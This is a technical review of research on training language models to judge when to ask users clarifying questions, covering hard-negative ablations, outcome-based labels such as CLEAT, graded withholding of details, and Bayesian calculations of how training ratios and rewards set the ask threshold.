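The skill carried over to new subjects. On banking and telecommunications questions, the fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro asked for clarification on about 6.9% and 10.7% of the hard negatives, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on about 70.8% and 61.3%. But the researchers made those questions by the same process, so the result doesn't show that the model would handle other kinds of hard negative.

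ClariEdge has no hard negatives that come with retrieved documents. The fine-tuned Granite-4.1-3B got every question right in that part of the test, but this may reflect the data more than the model's ability. The clear questions had arisen in conversation, whereas people had written the ambiguous ones on request and a program had attached them to a conversation. A model could learn to detect which questions had been attached.

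### What happened without the hard negatives

To measure what the hard negatives contributed, He and colleagues trained Granite-4.0-micro twice, once on all 3,509 examples and once without the 742 hard negatives. The table shows how often each version classified the test questions correctly.

| Training data | Ambiguous | Easy clear | Hard clear | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 84.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
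| Hard negatives removed | 97.1% | 97.5% | 35.4% | 84.6% |

Without hard negatives in training, the model asked for clarification needlessly on 51 of the 79 hard test questions, compared with 10 when trained with them. But it missed only 3 of the ambiguous questions, instead of 16. Over the whole test set, the hard negatives prevented 43 needless requests for clarification and caused 13 missed ones. If a wrong guess is more than about three times as bad as a needless request, the model trained without hard negatives does better on this test.

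Part of the change is a greater reluctance to ask, but a rough calculation indicates that the model also became better at telling ambiguous questions from hard negatives. The calculation assumes that the model gives each question a score for ambiguity, and that the scores of the two kinds form bell curves of equal width. If the ask threshold of the model trained without hard negatives were raised until its needed-ask rate fell to 84.6%, it would still ask about roughly 31% of the hard negatives. The model trained with hard negatives asked about 13% of them.

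Removing the hard negatives also raised the underspecified share of the training set from about 28% to 35%, which can by itself make a model ask more readily. The results on easy questions suggest that the higher share was not the main cause. Accuracy on them fell by only one percentage point, from 3 needless questions in 200 to 5, and a general push toward asking should have produced a larger increase.

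This argument has two weak points. Easy questions are far from the ask threshold, so a moderate push toward asking might not change how the model responds to them. The ratio also changed more among questions without retrieved documents than in the data overall, because all the hard negatives are in that group. In the test set, ambiguous questions make up 31% of the group with the hard negatives and 54% without them, and the training set probably has similar proportions. Still, the model had not simply begun to ask whenever it had no documents. The test set has 50 easy questions without documents, and even if all five needless clarifying questions were about these, the model asked about only 10% of them, compared with 65% of the hard negatives.

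One more training run would identify the cause by replacing the 742 hard negatives with 742 easy clear questions, also without documents, keeping the size of the training set and both ratios the same. If accuracy on the hard test questions remained near 35%, the cause would be the kind of clear question, and if it returned to near 87%, the cause would be the ratio.

### Labeling a task by what a question changes

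Reviewers can disagree about whether a request is ambiguous, and an ambiguity they find may not affect the model's result. A developer can instead run the task from the same point with and without a question, and label it "ask" only if the question improves the result.

Suppose that, for the request that doesn't name a client, asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the name is in last week's emails and the model always finds it, proceeding scores 1.0 and asking scores 0.9, so the label is "proceed". If the emails are deleted and the model guesses correctly a quarter of the time, proceeding scores 0.25 on average and asking still scores 0.9, so the label is "ask".

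Zhang and colleagues used an early form of this method in 2024. For each factual question, they simulated several users, each of whom expected a different one of the recorded answers. The model generated six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and a second model gave a final answer. Each response's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If a factual question had two readings, a good clarifying question could satisfy both users and score 1.0, while a direct answer could score at most 0.5. The researchers used these scores to rank the responses for preference training.

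Labels of this kind can differ from human judgments of ambiguity. When a separately trained classifier decided whether the Llama 2 system should ask, agreement with the human labels rose from 53.7% to 59.0%, but the answer score fell from 24.3 to 23.9. The likely reason is that clarifying an ambiguous question doesn't help if the model can't use the reply.

### CLEAT

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, repeat the comparison throughout training. They call the benefit of a question its residual query value:

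*g*π(*h*, *z*) = *Q*π(*h*, *z*) − *V*π(*h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *z* is the detail to ask about, and π is the model as it currently behaves. *Q* is the expected score if the model asks about *z* before continuing, and *V* is the expected score if it continues without asking. The method estimates the value by subtracting the average score of runs that continue without asking from the average score of runs that ask. Both sets of runs start from the same conversation and have the same hidden user goal.

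A question can reveal a lot about the user without helping with the task. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Knowing the user's favorite airline is useful in general but doesn't help with this choice, whereas knowing when the user has to arrive does.

The value of asking also changes as the model learns. One instruction in their training data asks for a Python script that reads a spreadsheet file and calculates an average, without naming the column. Before training, the model wrote a script that always used the first column, but after training it wrote one that lets the user choose the column by name, which made a question about the column less useful. A task can therefore become a hard negative during training, and labels computed at the start can go out of date.

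At each point it examines, CLEAT makes five runs. Two continue as usual, two ask about a promising detail, and one asks about another detail. The results train both the main model and a small controller, which learns to predict the value of a question without making the runs. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the model proceeds without a question.

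Five runs give a very noisy label. If every run has an even chance of success, the difference in success rate between two runs that ask and two that continue has a standard deviation of 0.5. This is less of a problem for CLEAT because the controller learns from many such differences, and much of the noise averages out. A developer who wants a reliable label for each task needs many more runs. Fifty of each kind would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

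Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on IN3, a set of vague and fully specified instructions. Judgment accuracy in the table is the share of instructions on which the model correctly asked or proceeded. For vague instructions, recovery is the share of missing details, weighted by importance, that were supplied in the conversation.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Judgment accuracy | Recovery |
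|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| GRPO | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| GRPO with CLEAT's list of possible questions | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT without guided choice of questions in training | 79.0% | 64.5% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

Ordinary GRPO barely changed the model's judgment. A ready-made list of possible questions helped a little. Adding the paired runs and the controller together raised accuracy more, from 70.0% to 79.0%, but because they were added together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Also using the controller's predictions to guide which questions to try in training raised accuracy by another five points.

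CLEAT asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its overall accuracy was lower, so it must have been right on less than 84% of the fully specified ones. That puts its false-ask rate above 16%, which is high for an assistant that people use all day.

Other ablations covered six tests of travel planning, puzzles, customer service and false premises:

| Change to CLEAT | Drop in score (percentage points) |
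|---|---|
| Controller stays fixed while the model trains | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Controller doesn't guide which questions to try in training | 2.0 to 8.3 |
| Controller is absent after training | 0.4 to 6.1 |
| Information gain replaces predicted value as the guide | 0.8 to 11.7 |

Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the user's goal. Using it lowered the score most on airline customer service, from 35.0% to 23.3%. Each result is an average over three training runs, and the smallest drops in the table are well within the variation between runs. The large drops support the method's underlying idea that a question is worth asking only if it improves the result.

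### When outcome labels go wrong

Developers who use CLEAT's method to find hard negatives for training need to block questions in the runs that continue as usual. CLEAT lets the model ask its own questions in those runs, so a value near zero may mean either that no question was needed or that the model would have asked anyway.

CLEAT sets the penalty for asking a question to zero where a benchmark doesn't specify one. The true value of asking on a hard negative is then about zero, so a small error in the controller's prediction can lead it to ask a needless question. Even a modest penalty puts the value of asking on these tasks clearly below the threshold.

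*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gets the same labels from a much simpler setting, a shopping game in which the model must work out which item a customer means. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. At every step of 150 training episodes, Khebour and Krishnaswamy copied the game and continued it twice with a question and twice without. The paired runs shared random seeds, which reduces noise in the comparison. A small chooser trained on these results averaged 0.881, with large differences between training runs. Further reinforcement learning raised all five runs to about 0.940. The game has no real hard negatives, though, because the model sees a list of the items the customer could mean. A clear request comes with a list of one, so the model only has to check the list's length.

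Lucky guesses are the most serious problem. If most reports go to Northwind, a model that guesses Northwind will usually succeed, and the comparison will label the task "proceed". Such guesses are common in *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents that also see images from the user's point of view. In some of its tasks, the agent may need to ask which item the user means. A review of 78 successful runs on these tasks found 69 in which the agent chose the right item while at least two plausible items remained. Only three of the 78 runs included an answer that settled the choice.

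Using several simulated users, as Zhang and colleagues do, offers a way around this. A developer can run the sales-report task with a different intended client each time and change the records to match. If the emails name the client, the model will find the right one in every version. If nothing names the client, a model that habitually chooses Northwind will fail in every version but one.

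## Withholding different amounts of information

Suppose a developer writes the full sales-report request: "Email the third-quarter sales report to the client, Northwind, as a PDF." The simplest training set pairs it with a version that omits the quarter, the client's name and the format: "Email the sales report to the client." The model learns to proceed on the first and ask on the second, but neither version shows what to do when a user names Northwind and leaves out the quarter. A model that asks whenever anything is missing and a model that asks only when the client is missing behave identically on both versions, so training can't favor one over the other. How the model handles a partly specified request then depends on the tendencies it had before this training.

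*CLAIM* (2026), a method for teaching models to ask clarifying questions, adds a second training stage for a related reason. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the overall pattern, but the model may still be unstable or biased on requests near the boundary between asking and answering.

Tests of research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations, suggest how models treat partly complete requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took complete research questions and removed the scope (such as a period or a population), replaced technical terms with generic words, dropped the user's preferences about the answer, or did all three. A judge scored every answer against the needs of the original question. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on one of the three question sets.

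| Version of the question | Answer score | Runs in which the agent asked the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | Not reported |
| Preferences removed | 0.496 | 0.0% |
| Scope removed | 0.466 | 1.7% |
| Technical terms made generic | 0.449 | 9.5% |
| All applicable types removed | 0.215 | 18.1% |

Removing one type of information lowered the agent's score by roughly a fifth to a quarter, yet it asked in fewer than one run in ten. The rows cover different subsets of the questions because not every question contained every type, and only 27 had preferences to remove. On the other two sets, removing one type lowered scores less. The two other agents asked in at most 4.4% of runs under any condition. The prompts did not tell the agents that information might be missing.

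### The number of missing details and the importance of each

"How much is missing" can mean the number of missing details or how much each one matters to the result. For example, leaving out one important detail can ruin a task, while leaving out five trivial ones may make no difference.

A simple rule covers both. Let the importance of a detail be the part of the reward that the model loses if it gets the detail wrong. The model should ask about the detail when

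importance × chance of guessing wrong > cost of a question.

Suppose a perfect result scores 1 and a wrong guess about the missing detail lowers the score by *w*, the detail's importance. If the model guesses, and its guess is wrong with probability *p*, it scores 1 − *wp* on average. If it asks, it scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking, provided that the user answers correctly and the model uses the answer. Asking is therefore better when *wp* is greater than *c*.

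Here are made-up but plausible numbers for the sales report, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question. The report is equally likely to be for any of the user's four clients. The user usually wants the latest quarter and rarely cares about the format.

| Missing detail | Importance | Chance of a wrong guess | Expected loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quarter | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
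| Format | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Only the client is worth a question. The next table compares three policies on versions with zero to three details removed.

| Details removed | Never asks | Asks about every missing detail | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Format | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Format and quarter | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Client | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Format, quarter and client | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

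A model needs to ask a question for one of the versions missing a single detail, but not for the version missing two. If it decided by counting missing details, it would get one of these versions wrong.

The rule treats each question as a separate interruption, but people don't quite experience them that way. Once the model has to ask about the client, adding "and do you want the third quarter?" might increase the burden on the user by only 0.03, which is less than the 0.08 at stake. The chance of a wrong guess can also depend on what else is missing, as the regret did in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. If the records show that Northwind received the second-quarter report in August, the third quarter is a safe guess when the request names Northwind and a weaker one when it doesn't.

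Wrong answers from the user also shift the threshold for asking. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent that builds block structures from instructions that often omit a color or a number of blocks. A right guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each question loses 5. The importance is 20 points, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 25%. The agent guessed missing block counts correctly only about 65% of the time, so it asked. But the 25% threshold assumes that the answers are always correct. When the agent asked vague questions, such as how many blocks "the stack" should have, the model playing the user answered wrongly 23% of the time because the question didn't specify which stack. At that error rate, asking earns an average of 0.4 points, while guessing earns 3. Asking becomes worthwhile again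 if the question names the stack.

A model can also apply the rule without any training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that simulates possible answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and asks the question when the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences on a benchmark called ADAPT, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by around 6%. These results support using the rule as a training target, but they don't show that a model would learn it from training.

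### Finding out which details matter

The details that users omit most often aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) hid one to three kinds of information from software bug reports and had a coding agent attempt the fixes. They estimated each kind's contribution to success with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one kind of information over different combinations of the others. The software version or environment was missing from only 3% of a sample of badly incomplete reports but accounted for 16.3% of the total estimated contribution. References to outside material were missing from 15% and accounted for 6.5%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranking may not hold.

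Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these importance weights in the reward for a small question-writing model. The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs when it got answers to this model's questions, which averaged 3.0 per bug, compared with 35.6% after 5.1 questions from GPT-5. It fixed 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full reports. When the researchers trained the question-writing model without the weights, the agent fixed 32.0%. This version also asked fewer questions, 2.2 on average, so the drop may not come entirely from asking about the wrong things.

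The importance of a missing detail also depends on what the grader checks. In *AM-Bench*, unclear or missing goals reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear or missing constraints, such as which files an agent may open, reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with those constraints by 73.0 points. If a reward measured only completion, a missing constraint would hardly matter, and the model would learn not to ask for permission.

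### Training with 1 to 15 missing details

The most detailed experiment with graded withholding involves image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to question a user about an image and then write a prompt for an image generator. They started with very detailed human-written captions of photographs. A language model split each caption into separate details and gave each one an importance between 0 and 1, along with a yes-or-no question for checking it. For a photograph of a road sign, the horse and buggy on the sign scored 0.9, while a tree in the scene scored 0.5. The researchers kept the 479 captions that had at least 20 details.

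For each caption, they picked a number from 1 to 15 uniformly at random and hid that many details. They chose which details to hide one at a time, with more important ones more likely to be chosen. Another model rewrote what was left as a short request of one to three sentences. The user simulator could see the whole caption but was instructed to answer only what the model asked.

After the questions, a judge checked which hidden details appeared in the model's description. The score, called recovered utility, is

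*u* = (total importance of the hidden details recovered) ÷ (total importance of all the hidden details).

If the hidden details have importances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the model recovers the first two, it scores 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8. But for the training reward, the researchers counted all details equally, which would make this score two-thirds. Importance therefore affected which details they withheld but not the reward for recovering them. The two versions of the score had correlations of at least 0.985.

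Training compared 32 attempts at each request, much as GRPO does. One model trained with a patient simulator that answered every question, and another with an impatient one that could stop answering at any point. The table shows the average share of hidden details that each model recovered when tested with a patient simulator on 78 new captions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | No questions allowed | One question per hidden detail |
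|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient simulator | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient simulator | 18.2% | 76.4% |

The improvement comes almost entirely from better questions, since the trained models were little or no better at guessing. It also did not depend on the simulator volunteering information. In an audit of the simulator's answers to the patient-trained model, only 1% of the hidden details it revealed were unrelated to the question. The questions were often broad, though, and 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details.

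Better questions also helped people in a study with 76 participants and 456 rounds, where each person tried to recreate a photograph by writing a request and answering questions. With the patient-trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model, and the final descriptions and images were closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but rounds still took less time, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534. Participants decided when to stop, so the study didn't test the model's judgment about whether another question was worthwhile.

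### Teaching the model to stop

Two design choices kept this training from teaching the model when not to ask. Every episode removed at least one detail, so the model never saw a request that was already complete. The training also fixed the number of questions at one per hidden detail, unless an impatient simulator ended the questioning early. The model therefore never had to decide whether to continue, even though the number of hidden details varied.

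Pranav M R and colleagues then tested what happened when the models could stop asking on their own, up to a limit of two questions per hidden detail. The trained models got 0.45 to 4.78 fewer answers on average than with the fixed number, depending on the model and the simulator. Recovery fell by 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points.

The models asked too few questions to maximize their training reward, which had no penalty for asking. With a penalty, some of the stopping might look sensible. The test captions had about 8.6 hidden details on average, and the impatient-trained model with a patient simulator skipped an average of 4.78 questions. Since its recovery fell by at most 13.3 points, the skipped questions would have recovered less than 3 points each on average. Over the full set of questions, it gained nearly 7 points per question compared with not asking. It seems to have stopped when further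 questions had become less useful, which is reasonable if a question must recover at least 3 points to justify the user's time. But it wasn't trained to weigh recovery against the user's time, so a different model might stop at any point.

The experiment didn't measure how often the trained models would ask questions when a request was complete, because even the test captions all had at least one detail hidden.

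Adding complete requests would require a different reward, because recovered utility is zero divided by zero when nothing is hidden. The formula also rewards the wrong behavior if the developer penalizes questions. Suppose each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward and all details count equally. When only one detail is hidden, recovering it adds 1, so it is always worth asking about. When 15 are hidden, recovering each one adds only 0.067, so none is worth asking about. The model would learn to question users who had left out one trivial detail and to guess for users who had left out nearly everything.

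A better reward is the share of the whole task's details, weighted by importance, that the final description gets right, minus a penalty for questions. In a task with 25 equally important details, each is then worth 0.04 whether the request omits one or 15, and the model earns 1 if it proceeds on a complete request. Pranav M R and colleagues define this whole-task score but don't train on it. Using it with a question penalty is a suggestion, not something they tested.

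An older dataset, *Ask-before-Plan* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), did teach the decision to stop asking. Of its travel requests, 10% had no "indefinite" details, 30% had one, 30% had two and 30% had three. About two-thirds of these details were missing facts, such as the budget or departure date. The rest were user requirements that no option in the database could meet, such as an unavailable type of accommodation, so the model had to check the search results as well as the request.

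The model decided before every turn whether to ask a question. A request with three unspecified details therefore gave three examples of asking and, once the user had answered, one of stopping. The 1,000 training conversations contained 2,800 of these decisions, and 1,000 of them were decisions to stop. Although only a tenth of the requests were complete from the start, more than a third of the decisions came when nothing was left to clarify.

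After supervised fine-tuning, LLaMA-3-8B made the right decision on 99.4% of turns and got every decision right in 98.2% of conversations. GPT-3.5, prompted with the same information, scored 47.0% and 16.9%. The fine-tuned model was tested on data made in the same way as its training data, with 11 types of indefinite detail, so it may have learned something close to a checklist. Every gap in the data also called for a question. *Ask-before-Plan* therefore offers evidence that a model can learn to stop asking once everything on the list is settled, but not that it can learn not to ask about unimportant gaps.

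### Sorting removals by their effect

Unimportant gaps are a by-product of *LHAW*, which tests whether each removal from a long task mattered. A language model first divides the information in a request into four kinds:

| Kind | What it specifies | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary", with no indication of length or audience |
| Constraint | Rules, limits or methods | "List top customers", with no definition of "top" |
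| Input | Where to find the data | "Use the latest dataset", with several available |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team", with several teams |

The method can hide a detail by deleting it, replacing it with something vague such as "the file", or replacing it with a generic phrase such as "an appropriate format". In a trial on 233 candidate removals from office tasks, vague wording caused consistent failure most often, in 173 cases, compared with 151 for generic phrases and 146 for deletion. This may be because an agent notices a gap in a sentence more easily than a reference to "the file", which sounds as if it means something.

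The method chooses what to remove by multiplying each detail's criticality by one minus its guessability. This is nearly the left side of the importance rule, except that a language model supplies both numbers and can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. These estimates can be wrong. In one example, the method takes a payroll request and deletes the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, and the expected question is what to calculate. But the shortened request still asks for a spreadsheet with a column called "Total Earnings", so an agent could easily work out what the user wanted.

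The agent therefore attempts each shortened task several times without a user to ask. If it fails every time, the removal is outcome-critical. If it sometimes succeeds and its runs end differently, the removal is divergent. If it succeeds every time, the removal is benign. In a fourth group, the removal turns the request into a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. The pipeline discards these tasks, but a training set could keep them if the developer changed the intended outcome to match.

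The finished benchmark has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. One of its three sources is MCP-Atlas, a collection of tool-use tasks. The figures for this source are averages across five models, with and without the chance to ask a simulated user. They show the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Effect of the removal | Without a user | With a user to ask |
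|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 94% | 94% |

On the benign variants, being able to ask made no difference on average. These requests are missing information, but asking for it doesn't help, so a developer can use them in training as "do not ask" episodes. They are a kind of hard negative that developers get without extra work when they make underspecified tasks.

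The trial runs can also replace separate estimates of importance and guessability. If an agent completes 95% of runs with the full request and 65% with a detail missing, guessing lowers the completion rate by about 30 percentage points, and the developer can compare that drop directly with the penalty for asking a question. Divergent variants are especially useful because many of them fall between the extremes.

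However, three successful runs are weak evidence that a removal is harmless. An agent that guesses right 80% of the time will succeed three times in a row about half the time. If a wrong guess ruins the task, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2, enough to justify asking a question with a penalty of 0.1. To make sure that "do not ask" episodes really don't require a question, developers should run more trials on the benign variants or, as with other lucky guesses, change the hidden answer and see whether the agent still finds it.

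### How often the models asked too much or too little

*LHAW* also used a language model to examine every trial in which an agent asked a question. The model could mark a single trial for asking too much about one thing and too little about another.

| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
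| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

All five models are about a year old, but they show a familiar trade-off. The models that were least likely to ask too many questions were often the most likely to ask too few. The table understates how often models asked too few because it leaves out trials in which they asked none, and Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the benchmark's coding tasks.

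On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked only somewhat more often when the missing information was outcome-critical (74% of trials) than when it was benign (58%). The agents' instructions may have encouraged this, since they warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told the agent to ask for missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also adjusted to the user's availability. It asked an average of 0.99 questions per trial when the removal was outcome-critical and the prompt described a user waiting to help, but only 0.22 when the removal was benign and the user was a busy executive. These models already followed both sides of the importance rule to some extent, and graded training could improve this.

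### Spreading episodes over the levels

No published experiment appears to compare different ways of spreading training episodes over these levels, so the advice here rests mostly on reasoning.

The episodes in which the model should proceed without asking should mix complete requests with requests missing only harmless details, perhaps half and half. If all of them are complete, the model can learn to ask about any gap. Complete requests are still necessary because they give the model practice with the easiest and probably most common case.

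Most episodes that need a question should probably lack one important detail, and a smaller number should lack several. A little evidence from real requests supports this. Wen and colleagues collected 176 questions that researchers had to rewrite with more information after getting an unsatisfactory answer. Only 21% lacked more than one of the three types of information. The questions came from three junior researchers, so a developer with logs of real requests should use the logs instead. Spreading the number of missing details evenly from 1 to 15, as in the image experiment, gives the model a lot of practice with requests that leave out more than most people do.

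The number of missing details shouldn't predict whether the model should ask. When details are removed at random, it does, because removing more of them makes it more likely that an important one is missing. The sales report's three details give eight possible versions, four of which lack the client. A model that asked whenever two or more details were missing, regardless of which, would be right on six of the eight. To prevent this, the developer can choose the versions so that the client is missing from half of those lacking one detail and half of those lacking two. Removing important details more often, as Pranav M R and colleagues did, produces few requests that lack only trivial details, which are the ones that teach a model not to ask about a missing detail.

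Some episodes should fall on each side of the ask threshold, but not right next to it. When only the quarter is missing, asking earns 0.90 and guessing earns 0.92 on average. Each guess earns either 1.0 or 0.6, so it would take roughly 250 attempts to detect a difference that small. Training on such a task mostly adds noise, and the wrong choice lowers the expected reward by only 0.02. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the model would learn more per episode from tasks where guessing reduces it by about 0.03 or 0.3 on average.

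A small experiment could test much of this advice. A developer would train one model only on complete and badly incomplete requests and another on the full range, keeping the number of episodes and the share of underspecified tasks the same. The developer would then give both models new tasks and plot how often each one asks questions against how much information was withheld. This would show whether the intermediate episodes taught anything that the extremes did not.

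## Calculating how the ratio and the reward set the point at which a model asks

The share of underspecified tasks in a training set affects how readily a model asks, even if every task is well made. Suppose 16% of real requests need a clarifying question, but half of the training tasks do. The model then learns that missing details are much more common than they are, and it asks even when it has only slight reason to suspect that something is missing. Bayes' rule gives the size of this shift.

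### A model that imitates examples

Suppose a vague phrase such as "the usual people" appears in half of the requests that need a question and a fifth of those that don't. Out of 1,000 real requests, 160 need a question. The phrase appears in 80 of those and in 168 of the other 840, so 32% of the requests that contain it need a question. If half of 1,000 training tasks are underspecified, the phrase appears in 250 tasks that need a question and 100 that don't, so 71% of the training tasks that contain it need one. A model that imitates its training examples and picks the more likely action will ask whenever it sees the phrase. In real use, about two-thirds of those questions would be needless.

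The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Call the base rate π and the underspecified share *m*. Before the model reads a request, the odds that it needs a question are π/(1 − π) in real use and *m*/(1 − *m*) in training. The phrase multiplies both by the same factor, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The model asks when the odds it learned in training are above 1, which happens when the true odds are above

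[π/(1 − π)] ÷ [*m*/(1 − *m*)].

The table applies this to a base rate of 16%. The last column shows how many times worse a wrong guess must be than a needless question for the threshold to be right.

| Underspecified share | Threshold in true odds | Ask threshold | Cost of a wrong guess ÷ cost of a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.62 | 78% | 0.3 |
| 16% | 1.00 | 50% | 1 |
| 22% | 0.68 | 40% | 1.5 |
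| 50% | 0.19 | 16% | 5 |
| 79% | 0.05 | 5% | 20 |

With a half-and-half mix, the threshold always equals the base rate. The shares of 16%, 22% and 79% come from three question-answering datasets on which Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask. A developer who copies the share in whichever dataset is available also makes an assumption about how bad a wrong guess is, probably without noticing.

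Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the reverse calculation, from the threshold a developer wants to the training set that produces it. The developer multiplies the number of negative examples, here the fully specified tasks, by

[*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀],

where *p*\* is the desired threshold and *p*₀ is the threshold the learning method normally uses. For a model that picks the likelier action, *p*₀ is 0.5 and the second factor is 1.

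In the sales report example, if each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and guesses always fail, a useful question gains 0.9 and a needless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward when the chance that the request needs a question is above 10%. The factor is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Out of 1,000 real requests, the developer keeps all 160 that need a question and about 93 of the 840 that don't, so 63% of the requests kept are underspecified.

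### What the calculation assumes

Elkan's proof requires that only the ratio change, so the developer must thin out the fully specified tasks without changing the mix of tasks among them. Deleting only the hard negatives, for example, changes what the model can learn to distinguish as well as how often it sees each kind of task.

The formula can help separate the effect of the changed ratio from the effect of losing the hard negatives in the ClariEdge experiment. If removing the hard negatives raised the ambiguous share in training from 31% to 54%, as it does among the test questions without documents, the ratio alone would cut the threshold odds to about 38% of their former value. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the model would then have asked about roughly 24% of the hard negatives, but it asked about 65%. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the lack of hard negatives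 in training rather than from the changed ratio.

The model also has to learn the training frequencies accurately, and a short round of fine-tuning may leave much of its earlier reluctance to ask in place. It must also pick the likelier action every time. A model that samples actions in proportion to their probabilities has no sharp threshold, and would ask in response to about 71% of the requests with the vague phrase instead of all of them.

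Elkan doubted that changing the ratio was a good way to move the threshold, because he argued that it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree classifiers. One of his reasons may also apply to language models. Naive Bayesian classifiers usually rank examples correctly but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If a model estimates a 0.1% chance that a request needs a question when the real chance is 20%, multiplying the odds by five raises its estimate only to about 0.5%, and it still doesn't ask.

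His advice was to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterward, using the classifier's probabilities. If those probabilities are too extreme, the developer can find the best cutoff by trial. Applying a cutoff is easy with a model like Khebour and Krishnaswamy's, which has to begin every reply with a label for either a question or an answer. The developer can compare the probability of each label with the cutoff. It is harder with a model that writes a long chain of reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model reaches it.

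Elkan also showed how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. The correction multiplies the probability's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. For a request with the vague phrase, the half-and-half model gives a chance of 71%, or odds of 2.5. The old base-rate odds are 1, so multiplying by 0.16/0.84 gives odds of 0.48, or 32%, which is the true figure. Elkan therefore considered a balanced training set reasonable when the base rate is still unknown, since the developer can correct for it later.

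### Adding the reward

Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that supervised training counts a needless question and a wrong answer equally, as mismatches with the example the model is imitating, so the downside of asking doesn't affect the model's decisions. Reinforcement learning does take that downside into account.

Let *G*ᵤ be the reward gained by asking when the task needs a question, and *G*꜀ the reward lost by asking when it doesn't. Suppose that, going by the training mix, a request needs a question with probability *t*. Asking then gains *tG*ᵤ on average and loses (1 − *t*)*G*꜀, so it pays when the training odds *t*/(1 − *t*) are above *G*꜀/*G*ᵤ. Converted to true odds, the threshold is

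[π/(1 − π)] ÷ [*m*/(1 − *m*)] × (*G*꜀/*G*ᵤ).

For the sales report, *G*ᵤ is 0.9 and *G*꜀ is 0.1. With a base rate of 16%, the ask threshold is 10% at a share of 16%, 2% at a share of 50% and 0.6% at a share of 79%. The 10% threshold is the right one, because the ratio needs no adjustment when the share equals the base rate and the reward reflects the real consequences. A developer who moves from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and keeps the 63% mix gets a threshold of about 1%, because the ratio and the reward then both account for the harm of a wrong guess.

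Only the product of the ratio and the reward matters, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Raising the share of underspecified tasks from 16% to 50% has the same effect as cutting the penalty for a question from 0.10 to 0.02. To keep the 10% threshold with a half-and-half mix, the developer would have to raise the penalty to about 0.37. The increase only compensates for needless questions being rarer in the training mix than in real use, though the penalty may look harsh for ten seconds of a user's time.

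The ratio matters only for tasks the model can't tell apart. If a request is certain to need a question, or certain not to, its odds are infinite or zero, and multiplying them by five doesn't change them. Requests in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game are close to this certain. About 75% of the episodes in their supervised training set needed a question, compared with a third of the real ones, because they had added 18,600 synthetic episodes that all needed at least one. Under the formula, this should have lowered the threshold to about 14%. Yet the fine-tuned model asked in every ambiguous test episode and in none of the unambiguous ones, because the length of the item list shows whether an episode is ambiguous.

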